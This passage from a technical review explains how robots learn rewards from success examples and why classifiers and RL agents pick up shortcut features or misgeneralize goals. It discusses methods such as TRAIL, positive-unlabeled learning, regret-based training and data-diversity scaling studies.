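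Their method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to ignore such differences. It uses two extra sets of images, one from the demonstrations and one from the robot's attempts, chosen so that only irrelevant features can distinguish them. The first 10 images of each recording work well, because neither the person nor the robot has done much of the task by then. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, the program reverses the discriminator's training on them. This pushes the discriminator to stop using whatever features it was relying on, without the designer having to list them.

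TRAIL also ends the robot's attempts early when they seem to be going well. It starts a new attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above the attempt's median so far for 10 steps in a row. This keeps most successful states out of the comparison set, so success remains a good way to recognise a demonstration.

Żołna and colleagues compared TRAIL with a version of GAIL that also stopped attempts early, so the only difference was the unlearning. The robot earned 1 point for each step on which the block was lifted, up to 200. The table gives the approximate best score in the first 12 hours of training. *Augmentation* means randomly changing properties of the training images, such as brightness, contrast and cropping.

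| Task | Augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift the block | no | 115 | 165 |
| Lift it with two other blocks present | yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift it with two other blocks present | no | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, the robot needed both augmentation and unlearning. Augmentation alone can't hide the blocks' positions, because the discriminator must detect where the red block is. *Spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, helped slightly but didn't solve the problem either.

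The team also tested the discriminators on 25 demonstrations kept out of training. GAIL's scores approached 1 for the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, so it classified the new ones as robot attempts. TRAIL's discriminator scored both groups about the same. TRAIL also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a change that made GAIL with early stopping perform worse.

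Another test replaced the discriminator with a fixed rule like SQIL's, which gave demonstration images a reward of 1 and robot images a reward of 0. On the plain lifting task, robots trained with this rule eventually scored about half as high as those trained with TRAIL, and with the extra blocks they learned nothing. So a discriminator that perfectly separates demonstration images from robot images can still provide some guidance on an easy task, probably because the learning algorithm also trains on the demonstrations and passes their reward to similar states.

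A set of success photographs has no early images to use for unlearning, so the user would also have to photograph the scene before anyone starts the task, under the same conditions as the success photographs. Żołna and colleagues suggest recording random movements in both settings instead, which worked about as well as the early images. Neither option would remove a difference that appears only later, such as a shadow the user casts when placing the mug.

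### Treating the robot's experience as unlabeled

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) treats the robot's attempts as unlabeled rather than as failures, because some of them succeed. It uses *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a classifier on a set of known positives, here the demonstrations, and an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives.

Suppose a share η of the robot's states are successes. If the failures were known, the program could add up the classifier's loss on successes, with weight η, and on failures, with weight 1 − η. It doesn't know which states are failures, but it can calculate their part of the loss by subtraction:

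loss = η E_examples[−log D] + E_experience[−log(1 − D)] − η E_examples[−log(1 − D)]

The second term penalises high scores on all the robot's states. The third subtracts the part of that penalty that comes from successes, using the user's examples as substitutes for the successes hidden in the robot's experience. These two terms together estimate the loss on failures. The true loss can't be negative, but a neural network can push the estimate below zero by memorising the examples, so Xu and Denil set a lower limit on the estimate.

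The ideal classifier for this loss gives each state the score

D(*x*) = η P(*x*) / Q(*x*)

This is the same as Eysenbach's identity, with the robot's experience in place of the user's states and η in place of the user's success rate. It gives the true probability of success only if the robot's successes look like the user's examples. Suppose the robot puts the mug on the coaster half the time, and its lamp is on 10 percent of the time. With the mug on the coaster and the lamp off, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.45 = 0.56. With the lamp on, the formula gives 5, so the classifier can only output its maximum of 1. Both scores should be 1, so the lamp affects the score even when η is correct.

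The method can still help a real network, because the network has to give some of the robot's states high scores and can't do well just by recognising the user's pictures. Xu and Denil note that the loss doesn't determine which states get high scores, so this depends on the network.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated walking robot and on an arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each, and stacking had 200. The discriminator received images while the policy received numerical states, so any difference in performance came from the reward.

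All the methods learned to walk. In lifting, ordinary GAIL failed without augmentation. With augmentation, it learned more slowly than the positive-unlabeled version, which came close to the expert's performance. In stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabeled version did much better, though it didn't master the task. As training on lifting went on, GAIL's discriminator classified fewer and fewer new demonstrations as successes, while the positive-unlabeled discriminator kept accepting all of them. Both kept rejecting recorded failures.

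The team also changed the shapes of the irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's practice, so shape alone could separate the two sets. The positive-unlabeled version still outperformed GAIL. It may have coped because a shape that appears in none of the robot's states can't determine which of them should score highly. A lamp that is on in 10 percent of the robot's states could be harder to handle, since the network can give those states its high scores.

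The user or designer also has to choose η. In the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator classify everything as failure, a high one made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 worked best. The correct value should rise as the robot improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed.

### Later variations

Several later methods apply positive-unlabeled learning to fixed recordings of robots. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which introduced the ORIL method, also sets η to 0.5, and *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) uses the approach for recordings of mixed quality. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) first trains a positive-unlabeled classifier to find states that are very probably not part of a successful attempt, then trains the final classifier with only these "safe"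 states as negatives.

All three assume that the user's examples contain no mistakes. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) instead allows for mistakes in the demonstrations, so it treats them as the unlabeled mixture and the robot's behaviour as the known class.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared the positive-unlabeled loss with other ways to prevent overfitting. They trained more than 500,000 agents on 10 simulated tasks with different combinations of settings. Spectral normalisation did best overall, but the positive-unlabeled loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations, which also seemed easier to overfit than demonstrations from trained agents. Drawing comparison states from as much of the agent's past experience as possible also worked best, perhaps because old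 failures keep the comparison set from filling up with successes. These agents received numbers rather than images, so the results provide little evidence about visual details such as lamps. In Żołna's image task, spectral normalisation had failed once extra blocks were added.

A designer who already knows which features are irrelevant can remove them before the discriminator sees the images. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) convert each video into a record of where brightness rises or falls sharply between frames. They compare the logarithms of the brightness, so a lamp that doubles the brightness of every pixel adds the same amount to both frames, and that amount cancels out. They also shift one frame by a pixel so that the edges of stationary objects stay visible.

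Their method doesn't need the designer to simulate different lighting, unlike the approach in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024), which learns stable features from artificially altered images. But it also discards colour, which the robot needs if it has to lift the red block and leave the blue one. New shadows from a lamp would still add edges to the picture.

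### Learning from successes alone

Some recent methods don't use comparison states. *RARM* (2026) needs only one successful demonstration. It estimates how far through the demonstration the robot is, and rewards progress only when it can confidently match the robot's situation to the demonstration.

*Dream2Reward*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), trains a model on a large collection of successful demonstrations by robots and people. Given the task in words and the last four images, the model predicts how a compressed description of the scene should change over the next half second. The reward compares this prediction with the actual change:

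reward = *a* · *g* − 0.3 (1 − *g*)

Here *a* is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *g* is 1 if the changes are equally large and shrinks towards 0 as their sizes diverge. If the robot moves in the right direction but only half as far as predicted, *g* is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If it stops when it should be moving, the reward is about −0.3.

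The method was designed to detect wrong movements, but it should also reduce the effect of a lamp whose light stays constant. The model predicts changes from the robot's own images, so the predicted and actual changes start from the same scene under the same light. An unfamiliar lamp could still make the prediction less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reward on 400 recordings of physical robots. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Robometer and 41 percent for another reward model, Robo-Dopamine. But the successes and failures also differed in who controlled the robot, which should be irrelevant to the score. People steered it in 200 of the 234 successes, while a trained policy produced all 166 failures. A model that could only tell human steering from the policy's movements, and guessed when it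 saw no difference between two recordings, would also have been right about 93 percent of the time.

Their reinforcement learning tests don't have this problem, because the simulator checked whether the robot had succeeded. On two tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, robots trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine learned neither. For the microwave task, the team also looked at the 20 percent of evaluations with the highest rewards from each model. The robot had closed the microwave in all of these with Dream2Reward, but in only 0.5 percent with Robo-Dopamine.

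## Which feature is learned when several fit every example?

Suppose the user takes all the success photographs at home, with the mug on its coaster and a blue tablecloth underneath. The robot practises on a white tablecloth and hasn't yet got the mug onto the coaster. A classifier can separate the photographs from the robot's states perfectly using the mug's position, the cloth's colour or both. The table compares a classifier that uses only the mug's position with one that uses only the cloth's colour.

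| View | In the training data? | Score using the mug | Score using the cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on coaster, blue cloth | yes, as success | high | high |
| Mug off coaster, white cloth | yes, as comparison state | low | low |
| Mug on coaster, white cloth | no | high | low |
| Mug off coaster, blue cloth | no | low | high |

Neither classifier makes a mistake on the training data, so the choice between them depends on the network and how it learns. More test pictures from the same two settings wouldn't reveal which feature the network uses. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore prioritizes accuracy on images where the features conflict, as in the last two rows.

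### Simple boundaries

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The cloth's color needs only one threshold, because anything bluer than a certain value is a success. The mug's offset from the coaster needs two, because the mug can be too far left or too far right.

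Researchers trained neural networks on datasets with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly by itself. Predicting the label required a single threshold with one of the features and four thresholds with any of the other 49. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the test examples, so that those features no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither the accuracy nor the confidence of the predictions, and the result was the same with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100 percent accuracy with the same amount of data, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

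Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small network and two useful features. One feature has a single threshold, like the cloth, and the other has two, like the mug's offset. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its error, gives almost all the weight to the simpler feature.

In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always had a 0 and a car, and the other always had a 1 and a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

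The bias toward simple features could persist even when complex features were more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted only 95 percent of the labels, while each complex feature predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95 percent of the test examples right. A combination of several independently trained networks didn't use the complex features either.

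*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studied the digits and vehicles again. By treating a network's top-ranked components as its most important features, it found networks that do use the vehicle. The 2020 result therefore reflects what standard training tends to produce, not a fixed limit of these networks.

A bias towards simplicity can also help. If the irrelevant feature were a complicated pattern of stains on the cloth, this bias would favour the mug. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites many studies that link the bias to good generalisation, and argues that its role differs between types of image task.

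### Predictive features and available ones

When we count thresholds, we assume that the network receives each feature as a separate number. But when the input is a photograph, the network has to extract the features from pixels, and some are much easier to extract than others.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. A simple linear readout of an untrained network's internal activity recovered colour most easily, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images where two features always predicted the label equally well. The networks learned colour better than shape, and shape better than texture. The feature they learned less well was sometimes harder to recover than before training, so the network had partly discarded it.

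Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network is a way to predict which features it will use that takes little compute. This is especially relevant to RCE's image experiments, where the encoder kept its random weights throughout, so a feature that is hard to read out at the start stays hard to read out.

In a separate test with strings of 32 binary digits, one feature was easy to extract and the other was difficult. When the easy feature matched the label 80 percent of the time and the difficult one 90 percent, the networks still relied more on the easy one.

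Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties of a feature in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated data in which they could vary each separately, for example by multiplying a feature's signal to make it more available. They scored each network's reliance on the shortcut from −1 to 1 relative to the statistically best classifier for the same data, with a positive score meaning too much reliance. One network scored 0.53. The bias toward the shortcut increased with the number of layers and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

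Their theory for a wide two-layer network shows how the two properties trade off. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

*a* × *μ*

where *a* is the strength of the signal and *μ* is the distance from the boundary to each class's average, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 0.85 to 1.04. The less predictive feature therefore wins if its signal is about 24 percent stronger. The derivation uses several approximations, so it is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

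A larger object in an image can provide a stronger signal. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a standard image network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. They also trained networks to classify birds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. The networks did better on birds with mismatched backgrounds if the team enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed the same pattern.

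A tablecloth that fills half the picture is therefore likely to be much more available than the mug's position on the coaster. Cropping both the photographs and the robot's images around the coaster would reduce the difference.

### Features learned early

Networks also learn some features faster than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study this with the *neural tangent kernel*, an approximation that describes how very wide networks learn. The error associated with each feature shrinks in proportion to

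e^(−ηλ*t*)

where *t* is the training time, η is the learning rate and λ tends to be larger for features shared by more of the training data. If λ is ten times as large for the cloth as for the mug, the network will have removed 99 percent of the cloth's error by the time it has removed 37 percent of the mug's.

This formula is for squared error, with which the network eventually learns both features. Success classifiers usually train with a logarithmic loss, which can make an early lead permanent in practice. This loss pushes up the score of a success photograph with a strength of 1 − D, where D is the current score. At the start, D is about 0.5, so the push is about 0.5. Once the cloth has raised the score to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, which puts little pressure on the network to learn about the mug. Researchers call this *gradient starvation*.

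Lim and colleagues find that common features can also keep more influence after training with squared error. In a linear network, and under simplifying assumptions, the weight for a group of similar examples is

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

Here π is the group's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the average variance within groups. If *m* is 1 and σ² is 0.5, a group with 45 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5 percent gets 0.09. If the examples within each group were identical, both weights would be 1.

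*Position* (2026) summarises evidence that networks first learn differences between the classes' averages, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated patterns. A blue cloth changes the average image. If the mug and the coaster appear all over the table, their relation barely affects the average and shows up mainly in how their positions vary together, as in the Gaussian's covariance matrix. But the paper warns that networks may instead favour patterns that are common in the data, and that simple patterns may happen to be common.

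The training algorithm can change this order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses simplified linear networks, where standard gradient descent learns components one at a time, starting with the strongest. An idealised version of Muon, a newer training algorithm, learns them all at the same speed. This might make the mug more likely to be learned, although the paper raises the possibility that faster learning increases reliance on spurious features.

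Learning order also explains only part of the gap between easy and hard features in a network's internal representation. According to *Representation biases* (2025), teaching the network the harder feature first narrows that gap but doesn't close it.

### What more data can change

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total for a rule is

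*L* + *N* × *d*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of examples and *d* is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions for one example. The table uses invented costs of 100 bits for a cloth rule and 600 for a mug rule that is always right. It includes one cloth rule that matches about 92 percent of the labels, which gives a *d* of 0.4, and one that matches them all.

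| Examples | Mug rule | Cloth rule, 92% right | Cloth rule, always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 140 | 100 |
| 1,250 | 600 | 600 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 4,100 | 100 |

With more than 1,250 examples, the mug rule has a lower penalty than the imperfect cloth rule, but it never has a lower penalty than the perfect cloth rule.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where the digit's shape determined the label and its colour was a less reliable clue. Networks used colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more. When colour was less reliable, they needed fewer examples to switch.

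More data could also do harm. In a second version, each image had a small watermark that helped predict the label, but using it meant memorising many patterns. Networks relied on the digit's shape with a moderate number of examples and on the watermark with more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

### A coin at the end of every level

An agent can learn the wrong goal in this way even if its reward is correct. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching a single coin at the far right, beyond obstacles and monsters.

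In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, each with a coin at the right-hand end. When they then tested it with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Repeatedly running into monsters would instead have been a failure of ability. The varied layouts of the 100,000 levels taught the agent to handle new levels, but the coin was always in the same place, so nothing in training distinguished "get the coin" from "go right".

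The agent consisted of a policy and a *critic*, which estimates future reward from the current image. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates for 950 images were much higher at the end of a level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent walk through the wall at the end. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the policy continued through it all 114 times the agent got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy had learned to move right, although both learned from the same rewards.

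CoinRun uses a reward rather than success examples, so it doesn't test a success classifier directly. Its critic is the closest equivalent because it also estimates how promising an image is, and it learned the wrong feature. With success examples, the problem can start earlier, because the reward comes from a classifier that may have learned to detect the cloth. The policy can then make a separate mistake, as CoinRun's policy did at the wall.

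The two situations also differ in how mistakes become apparent. If the coin is in the middle of a training level, an agent that runs past it gets no reward. A robot whose classifier relies on the cloth can get a high reward for leaving the mug beside the coaster if the cloth is blue. VICE's retraining would correct this only if the robot's own states included the blue cloth.

### Colour or shape?

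Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that models favour colour over shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite with far more agents. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The particular shape or colour also mattered, with the cross the most influential feature and black the least. There doesn't seem to be a fixed ranking that a user could rely on.

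Agents continued to favour features of their first goal even after 3 million steps of training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new one less. Success classifiers may behave similarly. If so, adding photographs on a white cloth later could be less effective than including them from the start.

### Moving the coin in some levels

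Langosco and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares increased that likelihood further.

Varying the coin's place within a limited area can work too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level and then found coins anywhere. But in a maze where Langosco's team placed cheese within an area near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until that area was quite large.

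The 2 percent figure doesn't hold for every task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from a wrong one in three simple maze games:

- **Cheese in the corner:** the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The agent needed about 10 percent of levels with the cheese elsewhere.
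- **Cheese on a dish:** the cheese is usually on a dish. About 1 percent of levels with the two apart was enough.
- **Keys and chests:** the agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible works well. The agent needed about 10 percent of levels with more keys than chests.

Their theory explains why a small share of levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough. If the share is 1 percent, an agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 1 percent of the maximum average reward. Training rarely produces a perfect policy, and a loss that small can easily go uncorrected.

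### Training on the levels the agent gets wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' solution is to show the agent these rare levels more often. Their program looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere has high regret, so the program selects more levels like that. They prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret can sacrifice only a little of the right goal to pursue the wrong one.

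In the corner game, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, instead of 10 percent. The strongest version, which edited levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked in all three games with as few as 0.001 percent. When the program had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past results, the same editing method did worse than random selection in the keys game. With no distinguishing levels, the method could succeed only if its edits created some.

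*CoinRun* (2023) describes another approach, ACE. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right, then kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. Langosco's agent never saw such levels during training, so ACE had extra information.

The regret method needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. A simulator can provide one, but a classifier that relies on the blue cloth would wrongly give the robot a high reward for leaving the mug beside the coaster on that cloth. The estimated regret would then be low, so it wouldn't lead the program to select the situation for more training.

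## How many examples are needed, and how varied must they be?

A user can stop the blue cloth from becoming a shortcut by changing it in some of the photographs. But a real scene has many nuisance features, and the user won't think of all of them. If these features change by chance between photographs, we can calculate how many photographs it takes for each feature to change at least once.

### Counting independent settings

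Suppose a ceiling light is on half the time, and its state in each photograph is independent of the others. The probability that it is on in all *K* photographs is (1/2)^*K*, and the probability that it is off in all of them is the same. The light therefore stays constant with probability

2 × (1/2)^*K* = 2^(1 − *K*)

The chance that such a feature stays constant is 1/16 across five photographs and 1/512 across ten. In a scene with 20 such features, on average 1.25 will stay constant across five photographs and about 0.04 across ten. Each extra photograph halves this number, so ten more photographs are enough for a scene with about a thousand times as many features.

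Photographs are rarely this independent. Suppose the user takes 200 of them in two sessions, and none of the 20 features changes during a session. Each feature then has the same value in both sessions with probability 1/2, so about 10 features stay constant across all 200 photographs.

| Photographs | Independent settings | Constant features out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each in a new setting | 5 | 1.25 |
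| 10, each in a new setting | 10 | 0.04 |
| 200 in two sessions | 2 | 10 |
| 200 in ten sessions | 10 | 0.04 |

The number of independent settings matters, not the number of images, and it can differ between features. If the user moves the gripper before every photograph but changes the lamp only once, 200 photographs contain 200 settings of the gripper and two of the lamp.

The user needs examples from more settings when a feature rarely changes. A lamp that is on 95 percent of the time will be on in all of ten independent photographs with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The user would need 59 photographs for a 95 percent chance of at least one with the lamp off. Lacking such a photograph matters less if the robot will work in the same conditions, because the lamp will be off in only 5 percent of its attempts. It matters more if the robot moves to a room where the lamp is usually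 off.

Most scenes contain both kinds of feature. If the share of time that a feature is on is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, its average chance of staying constant across *K* photographs is 2/(*K* + 1). Of 20 such features, about 3.6 on average stay constant across ten photographs and 0.4 across a hundred. The first few photographs rule out most of the features, but ruling out the last few takes many more photographs.

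A user who knows which features to vary can show each one in both states with two photographs, by changing everything between them. But a learner that models relations between features, such as the full Gaussian, could then infer that the lamp must be on whenever the cloth is blue. If the features instead vary independently and each is on half the time, the probability that two of them match in all *K* photographs, or differ in all *K*, is 2^(1 − *K*). Twenty features form 190 pairs, so on average about 12 pairs are still linked after five photographs and 0.4 after ten.

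The calculation also assumes that one exception is enough to rule out a feature. One was enough for the elimination table, but the Gaussian lowered the lamp's weight only gradually, and CoinRun's agent needed the coin to be placed randomly in about 2 percent of levels. These numbers are therefore minimums for most learners.

### RCE with fewer than 200 examples

Eysenbach and colleagues also tested RCE with fewer than its usual 200 success examples per task. It did about as well with 100 examples for reaching, 20 for pushing a puck and 1 for opening a drawer. They ran each test five times and reported only the averages.

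Reaching is the simplest movement of the three, yet it took the most examples. Eysenbach and colleagues don't explain this, but the way they generated the examples suggests a reason:

- **Drawer:** the examples differed only in how far open the drawer was, with the gripper always touching the handle. A drawer can only slide along one line, so an agent that tries to reproduce a single example will open it. The score was the distance it opened.
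- **Pushing:** the puck could be anywhere in a 10 cm square, with the gripper touching it. The examples have to show an area instead of a point, but 20 of them can outline a small square fairly well.
- **Reaching:** the gripper has to be at the object. If the object moves between attempts, as it did in one of the image-based reaching tasks, the agent has to learn a relation between two positions, and a single example can't show one.

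If this is right, the number of examples needed depends more on the shape of the set of successful states than on how hard the movement is.

In another test, the team replaced the success examples with a new sample every 100,000 training steps, which made no difference to performance. The new examples came from the same source, so they increased the number of examples without adding a new kind of variation.

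Even the usual 200 examples may contain far fewer independent settings. For hammering and opening a door, the examples came from the last 50 observations of recorded human demonstrations, and those from the same demonstration are likely to be nearly identical.

The table compares the number of examples that the main methods used.

| Method | Input | Success examples per task |
|---|---|---|
| DisCo RL | numbers or images | 30–50 |
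| VICE, in simulation | numbers or images | 500–10,000 |
| VICE, on a physical robot (Singh and colleagues) | images | 80 |
| RCE | numbers | 200, or 1–100 in the test above |
| VPACE, on a physical robot | numbers | 50, plus 50 for each simpler task |

Apart from the RCE test, these are the numbers of examples that researchers chose to provide. They don't show how few would have been enough or how varied the examples were. Each of DisCo RL's 30 block examples had an independent setting of everything that moved, whereas eighty photographs of a mug on one table contain only one setting of the table.

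### More demonstrations or more places?

Roboticists have directly compared the effects of the number and variety of examples, but in studies that train policies, not success classifiers. A policy learns to copy demonstrated movements, while a success classifier learns to recognise a finished task. The general pattern probably carries over to classifiers, because policies and classifiers both have to cope with unfamiliar lamps and tablecloths. The exact numbers may not, because a policy has to choose a precise movement at every moment and a classifier only has to judge whether the task is done.

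*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes experiments with two main tasks, in which a robot either pours water from a bottle into a mug and then puts the bottle on a coaster, or places a computer mouse on a mouse pad. People used a hand-held gripper to record 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 environments. The researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environments, using all or a fraction of the demonstrations, and tested every policy in eight new environments. They did the same with 32 objects in a single environment, and with 32 environment-object pairs, each with a different environment and a different object.

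Results kept improving with more environments and objects, but adding demonstrations of the same ones soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair (400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32). Spreading a fixed total over more environments also helped.

The researchers scored each policy from 0 to 1 and found that the shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law:

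1 − score = β × *N*^α

Here *N* is the number of environments, objects or pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. On the mouse task, a policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.93, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. By these figures, halving the shortfall from a perfect score takes roughly four times as many pairs. Improvement is much slower than in the calculation with evenly balanced features, where each new setting halves the number of features that remain. The calculation with a mixture of common and rare features also gives a power law, so rare features may partly explain the fitted curve, though many other things could produce the same curve.

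The researchers then used 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In new environments with new objects, the robot succeeded in 87.5 percent of the towel trials and 90 percent of the charger trials.

New environments were harder for the policies than new objects. With eight training objects, the policies already scored above 0.8 on new objects in both tasks, while the first few extra environments brought smaller gains. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16. The researchers varied lighting, background and surrounding objects together because they change together in real use, so the results can't show which of them made new environments hard.

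Thirty-two environments were enough only when the policy also started with a pretrained image encoder and fine-tuned it. On the pouring task, a policy that did this scored 0.90, while one that trained its encoder from scratch on the same demonstrations scored 0.03. A policy that kept the pretrained encoder fixed scored 0.

### Variety that creates a shortcut

More variety can make the results worse if a nuisance feature changes along with the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a simulated robot on several tasks and increased the number of camera viewpoints from 2 to 10, but gave each task its own viewpoint. When they tested the robot on new combinations of task and viewpoint, its success rate dropped to zero. During training, the viewpoint alone identified the task, so the robot didn't need to learn any other cue.

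Large collections of robot data can have the same flaw, because different laboratories record different tasks in different rooms. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, contains more than a million recordings. In simulation, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, which is a task found only in another part.

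To explain this, Xing and colleagues use *mutual information*, which measures how much one feature reveals about another. Suppose the data come from two equally large sessions that share no objects and no camera angles, and that objects and angles vary independently within each session. The mutual information between object and angle, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (*C* + 4)

*C* is the total *entropy* (variety, measured in bits) of the objects and angles in the two sessions. If each session has one object and one angle, *C* is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle reveals the object completely. With four equally common objects and four equally common angles per session, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so *C* is 8 and the result is 1/3. With sixteen of each, the result is 1/5.

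More variety within each session therefore weakens the link, but only slowly. However many angles there are, the angle still identifies which session a recording came from. The link disappears if both sessions use the same objects and angles equally often.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained three kinds of robot policy on two sets of recordings that had different object positions and viewpoints. They then tested the policies on object positions from one set seen from the other set's viewpoints. All three failed every trial when the viewpoints within each set were too similar or the two sets differed too much. All three succeeded in some trials when each set covered a wider range of viewpoints or the two sets were more alike. More object positions per set also helped the two policies that received written instructions, but not the one that had only images.

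They repeated the experiment with a physical arm and two cameras, using π₀, a policy pretrained on large amounts of robot data. Each camera had recorded a different object with a different instruction. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often did the task associated with the camera instead of the one in the instruction.

| Training data | Reliance on the camera (0–1) | Success with swapped cameras |
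|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| With artificial views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object recorded by both cameras | 0 | 75% |

The recordings of the third object connected the two sets by showing that the same instruction can apply to both views, even though each original object was still missing one viewpoint. They also added data, which could explain part of the improvement.

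The same thing can happen with success photographs. Suppose the user photographs a book in the left slot of a shelf by day and in the right slot by night. The set shows both slots and both kinds of light, but a learner could conclude that the right slot counts as success only at night. A few daytime photographs of the right slot would correct this, but more nighttime photographs of it would not.

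Another way to avoid such links is to choose each setting at random. When people recorded demonstrations of sorting and stacking for *E-VLA* (2026), a robot policy designed for dark and blurred scenes, they swapped the red and green objects with equal probability, so an object's colour didn't reveal its position.

### What people collect for reward classifiers

Users who train success classifiers for physical robots usually collect their images quickly and in one place. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that learns tasks such as inserting a memory card or assembling a shelf. A person steers the robot through the task and presses a button when the task is done to label those images as successes. The researchers typically collect 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure from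 about ten attempts of ten seconds each, which takes around five minutes.

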